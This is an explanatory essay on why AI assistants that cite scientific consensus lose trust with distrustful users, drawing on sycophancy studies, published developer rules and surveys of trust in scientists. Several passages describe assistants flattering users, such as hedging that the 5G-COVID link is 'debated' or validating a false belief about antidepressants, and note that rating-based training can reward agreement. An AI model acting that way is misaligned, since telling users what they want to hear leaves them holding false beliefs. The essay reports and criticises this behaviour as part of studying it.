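# How AI assistants that defer to scientific consensus lose legitimacy with distrustful users

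## What happens when a distrustful user asks an assistant about settled science

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from very large amounts of text. On questions that researchers regard as settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism or whether human activity is warming the climate, assistants usually give the answer that most scientists hold, and they tend to give it regardless of who asks. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, varying the political identity that the user revealed. Five of the six took the same position on climate change with every user.

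Many people accept an answer that states the scientific consensus. A distrustful user doubts the honesty, motives or independence of the scientists or agencies behind a claim. Such a user may see the answer as official propaganda, and may then think less of both the claim and the assistant.

In this invented example, a parent who has distrusted health agencies since the pandemic asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism. The parent's one-year-old is due for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The assistant replies: "No. There is a strong scientific consensus that vaccines do not cause autism. The World Health Organization, the American Academy of Pediatrics and health agencies around the world agree on this. If you have concerns, please talk to your child's doctor." The parent writes back: "Those are exactly the people I don't believe. I asked you because I wanted to know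 what's true, and you just repeated what they say."

The reply is accurate, but it includes no study, number or explanation of where the idea of a link came from. Apart from the names and the word "consensus", it contains only "No" and the referral to a doctor.

Real assistants often offer more than this. After a poll found that one adult in three seeks health advice from chatbots, the Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the measles vaccine. Ross (2026) reports in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* that ChatGPT cited the official two-dose recommendation, but also appealed to the "best available evidence" on autism and explained the purpose of each vaccine ingredient. When the testers asked for key papers showing the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT promised to separate papers on real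 adverse effects from papers that had been retracted or contradicted by later work, and then listed none. A parent who already suspects concealment would probably notice that gap, though the test was informal and covered only one assistant, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

### Consensus, official positions and two ways to answer badly

The parent's objection treats scientific consensus and official positions as the same thing, as the assistant had also done. A scientific consensus is what nearly all researchers in the relevant field conclude from the published evidence. An official position is what a government agency or international body states. The two usually match, but not always. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose website had until then denied any link between vaccines and autism, changed it to say that studies "have not ruled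 out the possibility", according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

An assistant defers to consensus when it gives the consensus as its answer because experts agree on it, whether or not it also gives the evidence. The assistant in the illustration did not give the evidence. Adding links to agency web pages might not have helped much, because citations alone do not enable users to find out what evidence supports a claim, how strongly it does so, and how to question the result. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a framework for deciding when people may rely on AI output, calls the ability to find these things out "epistemic access."

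Once the parent has objected, the assistant could try to placate them by giving ground. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as inappropriate agreement, so an assistant can agree with a user who is right without being sycophantic. An assistant can also be sycophantic without saying "yes" outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, describes a user who asks whether 5G towers weaken the immune system and so cause COVID. The AI answers that there has "been a lot of debate" and that some independent researchers have raised concerns, but never states the consensus. In another of the study's examples, the user believes that a common class of antidepressants causes permanent brain damage. The AI makes a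 point about the drug companies' financial incentives that may well be true, but makes it instead of adequately challenging the belief.

In a worked example very close to the parent's case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues class a reply about vaccines and autism as sycophantic because it hedges with phrases such as "complex and still debated", and they approve a reply that leads with the scientific consensus. This is a sound test of accuracy, but the approved reply opens with the words that put this parent off. A good score for avoiding sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of how a distrustful user will receive the reply.

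The assistant could also go wrong by being condescending, treating the user as less able to understand or judge than they are. Anthropic's published statement of how it wants its model Claude to behave lists condescension about "users' ability to handle information" among the faults to avoid, along with lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance. Accurate information can have the same effect if the assistant gives it at the wrong point. Suppose the parent adds that a nephew stopped talking a few weeks after his vaccination. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), which deals with how ordinary people reply to harmful or misleading posts, warns that statistics set against a personal health story may seem dismissive even when the figures are correct. A table of autism rates is relevant to the nephew's case, but sending it without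 mentioning him would suggest to the parent that the story did not count.

### Changed belief, fair treatment and coming back

The assistant risks losing legitimacy with this parent, meaning the user's judgement that it is entitled to be heard on the matter and has treated them fairly, even where they disagree. Social psychologists developed the idea to explain why people follow courts, police and governments willingly, rather than from fear of punishment or hope of reward. An assistant cannot punish anyone, so it depends entirely on that willingness.

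Answering a sceptic successfully can mean at least three different results, and the parent could show any one of them without the others. Discussions of how to answer sceptics often treat them as a single result.

The parent's belief may be the only thing that changes. Suppose that after the objection, the assistant briskly describes a large study that found autism was no more common among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones. The parent finds the tone insufferable and deletes the app, but remembers the study and a month later no longer thinks the vaccine causes autism.

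Or the parent may feel fairly treated but remain unconvinced. The assistant asks what started the worry, responds with specifics, and admits which questions the studies leave open. The parent still suspects a link and takes the next question to a cousin who works as a nurse.

A user may keep using an assistant without trusting it or being persuaded by it. A parent who regards the assistant as a mouthpiece, and whose views on vaccines have not changed at all, may still ask it about a baby's rash at two in the morning because it is free and available.

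Each outcome therefore needs its own measure. Researchers can measure belief change by asking people to rate a belief before and after a conversation, and fair treatment by asking how the assistant treated them. The best evidence of continued use is whether people return, since those who say they will may not. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how dialogues with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, sorts participants' written comments in a way that keeps these outcomes separate. One category covers people who found the AI polite or nonjudgmental "even if it disagreed". Another covers scepticism towards an AI because it is a machine, and a third covers complaints that its arguments lacked a personal or emotional side. A participant could fit all three categories whether or not their belief had changed.

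Confusing the outcomes does practical harm, because a sycophantic reply can achieve two of them without correcting the user. A parent who is told that the question is still open may feel respected and come back often, but still hold the false belief, perhaps more strongly. Approval ratings may not reveal the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between AI replies. In each, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Those margins are small, ties were the most common result, and much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But the preference for validating replies was stronger when the user had shown little openness to disagreement, as the parent does in the second message.

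### Why deferring to experts is usually reasonable

The assistant had good reason to mention the experts, because the parent cannot settle the question alone. To judge a study of vaccines and autism, a reader has to know whether the groups of children were comparable, whether the diagnoses were reliable and whether the sample was large enough to detect a small effect. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks very few people have the data and the competence to answer even one such question themselves. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he points out that nobody has the time to become expert in more than a handful of fields. People therefore have to rely on others for nearly everything else.

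If a person is usually right about a subject, their word is itself evidence for what they say about it, as the philosopher Alex Worsnip explains in *Deference to Experts*. That evidence is stronger when other competent people examine the same question and reach the same answer, because the first person is then less likely to have made a mistake. A second opinion adds weight even if the experts don't work in isolation from each other, as long as they do some independent checking.

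Philosophers disagree about how far laypeople should defer to experts. Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, among others, have defended the view that people without expertise should set their own judgement aside and believe what the experts say. They argue that people who mix expert testimony with their own reading of the evidence will tend to be wrong more often, because they overrate their own reading. Jennifer Lackey replies that this view would require laypeople to accept even an expert's obviously absurd statement, so their own judgement must keep some role. Worsnip finds her objection stronger against deferring to a lone expert than to a near-unanimous field. He adds that someone without the training to read climate data is mistaken to try to work out the answer from it, even if they get the answer right.

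The assistant's reply was good for a parent who believes that vaccine researchers are broadly honest and competent. It passed on the best evidence that such a parent could use, and it takes ten seconds to read.

### Why the same answer fails with someone who doubts the experts

The argument for deference assumes that the experts are reliable, and the distrustful parent rejects that assumption. Worsnip observes that repeating the advice to defer cannot help, since the experts' reliability is what is in doubt. He notes that "expert" can mean either anyone the public regards as an expert or someone with a real record of being right. The assistant's reply establishes that the experts have public status, which the parent never disputed. The parent wants to know about their record, but outsiders can seldom check a record in a technical field without already knowing a good deal about the field.

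Appealing to "consensus" does not solve the problem either. Levy notes that practised dissenters rarely deny that most scientists disagree with them. They attribute the agreement among scientists to groupthink or political pressure. If the parent assumes that researchers would have announced "no link" whatever they had found, then a thousand researchers announcing it provide no better evidence than one. The parent reasons correctly from a mistaken assumption. The usual signs of a trustworthy source do not correct that assumption because, on Levy's account, people on both sides use those signs. Each side respects the credentials given by the institutions it trusts.

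A doubter can be reached through someone they already trust who in turn trusts the experts, such as a family doctor. KFF's *Poll* (2026) found that people without a trusted health care provider are more likely to believe vaccine myths or lean towards them. For people who have no such person, an assistant might seem to fill the gap. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which people who see human sources as biased or unreliable turn to an AI because it seems more neutral. That would explain why someone who has given up on health agencies would ask a chatbot at all, and why the parent replied so sharply about the press release. The parent had turned to the assistant to get around the agencies, and its first answer sent them back to those agencies.

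### Distrust can be partly warranted

Some of the parent's suspicion has a basis. Many scientists depend on grants for part or all of their salary, and they compete for prestige. Many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work, and Levy argues that we can only make sense of this replication crisis by supposing that scientists often care about things besides the truth. Worsnip calls it naive to think that politics and money never bias experts, and allows that some may lie. Experts can have doubts about agencies too. After the CDC rewrote its autism page, Sean O'Leary, who chairs the infectious disease committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he did not know whether people could still trust what came from the agency.

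Some doubt about the assistant itself may be warranted. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users are right not to defer to an AI system that hasn't been shown to be reliable on the subject, for instance because its training data are opaque or its record is poor. It is reasonable for a parent who cannot tell how an assistant arrived at "No" to ask.

But a general reason for suspicion does little to support a particular claim. Worsnip holds that people who believe all the experts are corrupt need good evidence for that theory to justify ignoring them, and should examine the sources they prefer just as critically. Some suspicion also comes from misunderstanding how scientists work. Levy cites work suggesting that many laypeople think good scientists check everything for themselves, so the way researchers routinely rely on one another can look to them like collusion.

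The parent may be right that agencies have made misleading statements and that researchers have careers to protect, but neither point is evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism. An assistant can agree with both and still answer "No", though it has to take care not to dispute the points that are valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count strongly challenging a valid claim as an error, which they call inappropriate pushback. A reply that defended the agencies on every point would make that error, and a distrustful user is the most likely to notice it.

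## How assistants come to side with the scientific consensus

An assistant's answer about vaccines depends on the text its model learned from, the ratings that people or other models gave its practice answers, the rules its developer wrote, and any web pages it looks up before replying. Developers have published many of their rules but much less about the training text and the handling of search results, so explanations of how those last two favour the consensus are partly inference. A parent who asks how an assistant arrived at "No" can get only part of an answer, even from the company that built it.

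### Training text and ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and picks up the claims writers make along with grammar. Most developers now keep the contents of these collections secret, but in 2020 OpenAI described the text used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. During training, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about three times, but through less than half of a far larger collection of general web pages. Wikipedia's policy is to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, which for vaccines are mostly medical journals and health bodies.

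A model trained on such a mixture of documents probably leans towards the consensus before anyone rates its answers. This is an inference, and nobody outside the companies can say how strong the lean is without knowing how many documents take each side.

The secrecy also allows a political explanation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, blames "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI. The paper also cites several studies that found a left-wing slant in models' answers on US political issues. A slant on tax or immigration differs from agreement with researchers about vaccines, but a user who already regards scientists as partisan has little reason to distinguish between them.

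After this first stage, human raters compare the quality of several replies to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Because raters often like agreement, this process can also teach sycophancy.

Developers generally ask raters to reward truthful answers, but a rater who has a few minutes to compare two answers about autism cannot read the studies. Many raters probably check replies against a health agency's website or what they take to be common knowledge. An explanation of how a study compared two groups of children takes longer to check this way than a statement of the consensus, and it contains more details that could be wrong. If raters do work this way, training would reward the bare appeal to experts as well as the correct conclusion, though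 this is conjecture.

Models can do the rating too. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution, a long statement of the values and conduct it wants from Claude, to generate training examples and rank responses. Such ranking can involve principles like those in an older list from Anthropic (2023), each of which is an instruction for choosing between replies. One favours the reply that "least endorses misinformation" and expands least on conspiracy theories. Others favour the reply that does most to acknowledge more than one correct answer, or that is least likely to judge and condemn the user. These principles could favour different replies to a question about vaccines and autism.

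The rating model can apply the principle about misinformation only if it already treats some claims as false, and it learned which ones largely from its training text. If that text favors one side on vaccines, the ratings can favor it too, without anyone having reviewed the evidence.

### Web search

Many assistants now search the web before they answer a factual question, and link to what they find. Search engines tend to rank established institutions highly on medical topics. Google, for example, asks the people who evaluate its results to hold health pages to a higher standard of expertise than most other pages. An assistant that relies on ordinary search results will therefore probably receive pages from agencies and hospitals first.

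It is harder to establish how the assistant then chooses among those pages. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) gives advice on weighing search results of differing reliability as an example of the more specific guidance that the company might give Claude. Anthropic adds that it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely.

Search can also lead an assistant to follow the official position instead of the scientific consensus. After the CDC rewrote its autism page in November 2025, an assistant that searched the site would have found the new wording, even if its model had been trained on the old wording. Its reply would then have depended on how much weight it gave one agency relative to the published studies.

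### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The latest edition, announced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks models to hold to five values, which are to follow what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, protect people's agency, and show care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dates from October 27, 2025. Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026.

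xAI has published many of Grok's system prompts, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. A new system prompt can change an assistant's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model, as the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025). xAI has rewritten Grok's prompts often. The version compared here dates from mid-July 2025 and may no longer be in force.

| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, January 2026 | xAI, July 2025 |
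|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with strong evidence | Be truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about | Match confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where official bodies disagree | Support claims with empirical evidence, not anecdotes |
| Contested political questions | Stay objective by default, with the user in control (2025 wording) | Give balanced information in neutral terms, without unsolicited opinions | Treat subjective views from the media and X users as biased; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have good evidence |
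| False balance | Give each view attention according to its support (2025 wording) | Try to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking | Look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions |
| Informing or steering | Help people understand and choose for themselves | Persuade only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument | Seek a non-partisan answer even if the user demands a partisan one |

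Two of the entries for OpenAI come from 2025. They probably still describe its approach, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new edition of its Model Spec with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment", and so risks paternalism. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice already made. The passage deals with what people want and do, and it is less clear how it applies to what they believe about vaccines.

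Anthropic makes the most explicit distinction between scientific evidence and official positions. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, meaning that it should be as confident as the evidence warrants, even when that conflicts with the official positions of scientific or government bodies, and it should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Claude should therefore answer "No" to the parent because the studies support that answer, and would have to keep doing so if an agency changed its position without new evidence. But these rules cover what Claude concludes and how confidently, so a reply could follow them and still cite only the World Health Organization.

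Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where consensus is lacking. Claude therefore need not set out two sides on whether vaccines cause autism, a factual question on which researchers agree. It should do so on whether a state should require vaccination for school, which is partly a moral question on which people differ. This condition assumes that the researchers' agreement is genuine, but users who believe that politics or money manufactured the agreement dispute this. Anthropic would still need some test of this kind, because otherwise any organised group could get equal space for a false claim by denying that a consensus exists.

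xAI has gone furthest in making suspicion of institutions part of its rules. In May 2025 it warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, as Fortune reported, and in July it added the instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Neither instruction required Grok to reject a scientific consensus, and the claim that vaccines cause autism would fail the prompt's own demand for empirical evidence. The parent might well prefer an assistant with such rules. But the instruction to seek sources from all parties could produce false balance if Grok treated a settled question as controversial because many people argue about it.

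### How far the rules determine the answers

New York Times reporters showed that a system prompt alone can change an assistant's political answers. According to The Decoder, they tested Grok under different system prompts that xAI had used over time, asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Under the prompt of May 16, Grok did not answer whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". After xAI told it in July to be "politically incorrect", it answered. The newspaper concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. The questions were political, so the test does not establish how far prompts can shift answers on settled science.

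Users also cannot assume that the published rules are the ones in use. After Grok posted antisemitic material in July 2025, xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Willison found that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. A distrustful user would have had good reason to doubt the public version of Grok's instructions.

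Even accurate published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Anthropic likewise warns in its preface to the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

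### The US government's demand for neutral AI

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids slanting answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

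In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 11 Reuters report that companies would have to measure political bias in their models in order to sell to the government. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures to comply.

The order applies only to government purchases, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* predicts that the changes companies make in response will also reach their public products. This is plausible, since maintaining separate models for the government and everyone else would cost more.

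The principle of truth-seeking supports the assistant's "No" on vaccines and autism, but it is harder to apply when the government disagrees with researchers. Since the CDC's change, a company could sell an assistant to a federal health agency whose own website contradicts the answer most researchers would call truthful. The order's wording leaves unclear whether the website or the researchers count as reliable.

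OpenAI published a measure of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." Its test checks for behaviours including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage of contested topics, and replies that amplify a user's emotional political language. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article from October 2025, objects that OpenAI never defines what it means by "bias". OpenAI does offer what it calls an operational definition, so the dispute is about whether a list of behaviours is enough to define bias.

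Fortune's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’* (2025) reported that Anthropic gave Claude a score of 94% for political even-handedness. To test this, Anthropic sends the model pairs of requests from opposing political standpoints and compares the quality of the replies. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

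This kind of test suits requests for the best case for and against a carbon tax, but it works poorly for questions about settled science, where the evidence strongly favours one side and equally favourable replies would mislead. The distrustful parent can't tell from a high score how the assistant handles vaccines. An assistant can treat Democrats and Republicans alike while giving both an answer that rests only on the authority of agencies that one group distrusts.

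### Little guidance on how to answer someone who rejects the source

The rules specify in some detail which position an assistant should take and how confident it should be, but they include much less guidance on how to present that position to someone who has just dismissed the experts who support it.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, addressed a similar case in which a user tells the assistant that the Earth is flat. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant says scientists agree that the Earth is roughly a sphere, then adds that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade the user. The reply is polite and accurate, but it gives the consensus without any evidence, which is what the parent complained about.

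OpenAI's work on political bias introduced a more useful rule. One fault it measures is "user invalidation", which means dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about the facts. An assistant could tell the parent that vaccines do not cause autism and pass this test, but it would fail if it also implied that only people with certain politics ask such questions. The measure covers one way of giving offence, but not what the assistant should offer a user who does not accept the source.

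Anthropic comes closer to that in its rule against manipulation. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, and Anthropic's examples are sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Citing an authority is not among the examples, though nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to exclude it. Claude should also respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning, and avoid "epistemic cowardice", or deliberate vagueness meant to placate someone. These rules favour showing the parent the studies and stating plainly what they found, though Anthropic does not spell out that application. Anthropic also hopes that people across the political spectrum will rightly see Claude as fair, but it does not give a method for achieving this.

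OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in October 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed material on kindness, and complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The new rulebook has a subsection on using context, including earlier messages, to understand what a user intends and prefers. A model following that guidance would have reason to change how it supports its answer after the parent writes "Those are exactly the people I don't believe".

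Developers have a reason to leave such matters to the model's judgement. The constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, warns that training on even a narrow rule can have broad effects. In its example, a model taught to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. The referral to a doctor at the end of the assistant's reply to the parent could easily come from such a habit, and a fixed formula for answering sceptics could become just as mechanical.

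Worked examples carry less of that risk than a formula. A developer could show Claude or ChatGPT several good replies to a parent who has rejected the health agencies, some beginning with a study and others with a question about what started the worry. To choose those examples well, the developer would need to know what such parents doubt about scientists and which replies they accept as fair.

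## Who distrusts scientists, and what they doubt about them

Most Americans trust scientists at least moderately. In October 2025, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 US adults and found that 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). Confidence in the military was about as high, while the figure for elected officials was 28%. Pew's question concerns scientists' intentions more than their accuracy, so someone with little confidence in scientists may still accept many of their findings.

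Among Democrats, 90% had confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of Republicans (both figures include people who lean towards the party). The Republican figure was 85% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, fell to 63% by December 2021 and has hardly moved since, while the Democratic figure has stayed between 86% and 91%. According to Pew Research Center's *Wave 182* results, only about half the sample answered this question, and the other half answered one about "medical scientists". Each party's figure therefore rests on little more than a thousand interviews, so a change of a point or two between years means little, but the 22-point fall among Republicans is far too large to be chance.

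Among Republicans, 34% had little or no confidence in scientists, compared with 10% of Democrats. Because the two groups are about equal in size, roughly seven in ten Americans with low confidence are Republicans or lean Republican. But most Republicans have confidence in scientists, so an assistant cannot safely guess a user's politics from their distrust, or their distrust from their politics.

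A lack of education does not explain the partisan gap well. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of those without a degree. Among Republicans, the figures were 15% and 13%.

Low confidence in scientists is usually mild. In the whole sample, 19% had "not too much" confidence and only 3% had none. In *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, the political scientist Ben Seyd (2025) warns against treating these answers as hostility, because a person may see too little reason to trust a scientist without actively distrusting them, and most surveys cannot distinguish the two. The parent who asked about the MMR vaccine might be in either group.

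### Distrust of agencies follows a different pattern

Republicans have recently become more likely than Democrats to trust information from the US government. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, found that 49% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, up from 26% in 2024. Among Democrats, the share fell from 72% to 41%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys.

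Democrats' confidence in scientists hardly changed between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, so many of them evidently distinguish researchers from the agencies that speak about research. *Americans' trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that only 12% of Americans trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal".

An assistant that cites a federal agency to support its answer will therefore put off different people in 2026 than it did in 2024. The parent in the example has distrusted the agencies since the pandemic. Another parent may have started distrusting them last year, and may want to hear from the researchers the first parent suspects.

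### Is there a general crisis of trust?

The largest recent study of the components of trust found no general crisis of trust in scientists. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede, Berger and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), trust in scientists averaged 3.62, and no country fell below the midpoint of 3. The United States scored 3.86, the twelfth highest. Three quarters of respondents agreed that scientific methods are the best way to find out whether something is true.

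Cologna and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the claim, spread by newspapers and books, that trust in scientists is low. They also found that distrust among conservatives is common to fewer countries than research from North America and Europe had suggested. In most countries they found no credible link between political orientation and trust in scientists. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left.

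The data come from a single survey in each country, so they show how high trust was but not whether it was falling. Seyd uses long-running surveys to track changes over time. About 40% of Americans have expressed a great deal of confidence in the scientific community since the early 1970s, with a dip after the pandemic, and trust in scientists has risen in Britain since 1997. Although the American average has been steady, Republicans were generally more trusting than Democrats until about 2000 and then became less trusting than them.

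Salisbury, in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, summarises the 2026 Wellcome Global Monitor, a British charitable foundation's survey of more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. The share who trusted science "some" or "a lot" rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, then fell to 72%. The share with little or no trust rose from 13% to 19%. These results are more recent than the 68-country study and weaken the case that there is no problem with trust in science, though a large majority still trusts it.

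Trust in science was again higher in the United States than the country's reputation suggests, with 52% of American respondents trusting it "a lot", twice the global share. This is compatible with Pew's finding that trust fell steeply among Republicans, because a country can have high average trust and a large distrustful minority.

van der Meer and Hameleers (2025), in *Science and the crisis of trust*, defend the language of crisis. They argue that people increasingly judge governments, companies, media and scientists together, so that anger at one damages the others. Populist politicians then present scientists as part of a self-interested or politically biased elite. The paper reviews earlier work and adds no survey of its own, and it accepts that scientists remain among the most trusted groups. Its account does fit the parent's reply, "Those are exactly the people I don't believe", which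 treated a United Nations agency, an association of American doctors and government health agencies as one group.

In the Wellcome survey, people who felt comfortable on their income were also about twice as likely to trust science "a lot" as those who found it difficult to get by (39% against 20%). Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, takes this as a warning against treating low trust simply as a lack of knowledge.

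### Doubts about motives rather than ability

Researchers commonly divide trust in scientists into four parts. Competence is the ability to do the work, integrity is honesty, benevolence is concern for other people, and openness is willingness to listen and be transparent. Cologna and colleagues measured all four with twelve questions.

| Component | Mean score (1 to 5) | Answers to one of the questions |
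|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% believe scientists are qualified to conduct high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% believe most scientists are honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% believe most scientists are concerned about people's wellbeing |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% believe scientists pay attention to others' views |

Many of the people who did not rate most scientists as honest were undecided. In total, 57% thought most scientists were honest, 11% thought they were dishonest, and 31% chose the midpoint.

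These averages include people who trust scientists completely. Pew's most recent questions about scientists' character, from October 2024, give a better idea of what distrustful people doubt, because we can compare the answers of the more trusting political party with those of the less trusting one. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports the answers of 9,593 US adults.

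| View of scientists | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 87% | 92% |
| Honest | 52% | 80% |
| Good communicators | 37% | 54% |
| Feel superior to others | 61% | 32% |
| Do not pay attention to society's moral values | 49% | 24% |
| Judgements just as likely to be biased as other people's | 62% | 36% |

The parties differ by only five points on whether scientists are intelligent, but by 28 points on whether they are honest and 29 on whether they feel superior. This supports the idea that distrustful people often accept scientists' ability but doubt their motives or independence.

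The support is only partial, because party is a rough stand-in for distrust (most Republicans have confidence in scientists) and a person can be intelligent without being right about vaccines. Some distrustful people also reject scientists' expertise. Cologna and colleagues found lower trust among people with "science-related populist" attitudes, who believe ordinary common sense is better than academic knowledge. Such a user may be unimpressed by researchers' qualifications and methods, even if the researchers are honest.

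Ghasemi, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists*, found that people trust climate scientists less than scientists in general, and that the difference is larger among conservatives and people on the right. A user who distrusts climate scientists may therefore still trust scientists in other fields.

The expert bodies the assistant named in its first reply are evidence of the experts' ability, which many distrustful people accept. Someone who suspects a cover-up may even hold that ability against the experts, because skilled people are better at hiding things.

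Other facts bear more directly on researchers' motives: who paid for a study, whether researchers in another country with different funders found the same thing, and whether outsiders can examine the data. Cologna and colleagues recommend that scientists be more transparent about funding and data, respond more to feedback, and avoid top-down communication. An assistant can report how open researchers were in a particular study.

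Pew also found that 47% of adults said scientists feel superior to others, and that the share who thought scientists were good communicators fell from 54% in 2019 to 45% in 2024. An assistant that repeats the experts' conclusion without explaining it may get the same reputation for condescension, although Pew asked only about scientists.

People also become more doubtful when scientists move from facts to advice. Among Republicans, 64% wanted scientists to establish facts and stay out of policy debates, and only 28% thought scientists usually make better decisions about science policy than other people. For example, the finding that vaccines do not cause autism is separate from the recommendation that every child should have the MMR vaccine. If an assistant does not distinguish them, a distrustful parent may reject the finding along with the recommendation.

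### Experiments that try to raise trust

One large experiment suggests that short messages do little to raise trust among the people who most distrust scientists. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) surveyed 7,800 US participants and found that liberals trusted scientists in most occupations more than conservatives did, though the size of the difference varied. They also tested five strategies for raising conservatives' trust, and none worked. The strategies were based on the theory that people distrust scientists for reasons related to their own motives, not simply through ignorance.

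The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data. The negative result is more credible because the journal had committed to publishing whatever they found. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that trust in scientists is fairly stable and that changing it would take more elaborate and time-consuming efforts, but the five failed interventions do not show that longer ones would succeed.

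The *Preregistration* (2026) for a new experiment on climate scientists reviews smaller studies, which have had more encouraging results. Trust rose in some studies when researchers shared data and methods openly, when readers learned that other teams had replicated a finding, or when a fictional scientist admitted the limits of their knowledge. Stating uncertainty helped on average but backfired in some studies. Messages calling for changes in personal behaviour or public policy lowered trust in climate scientists, which fits Pew's evidence that many people want scientists to keep to the facts.

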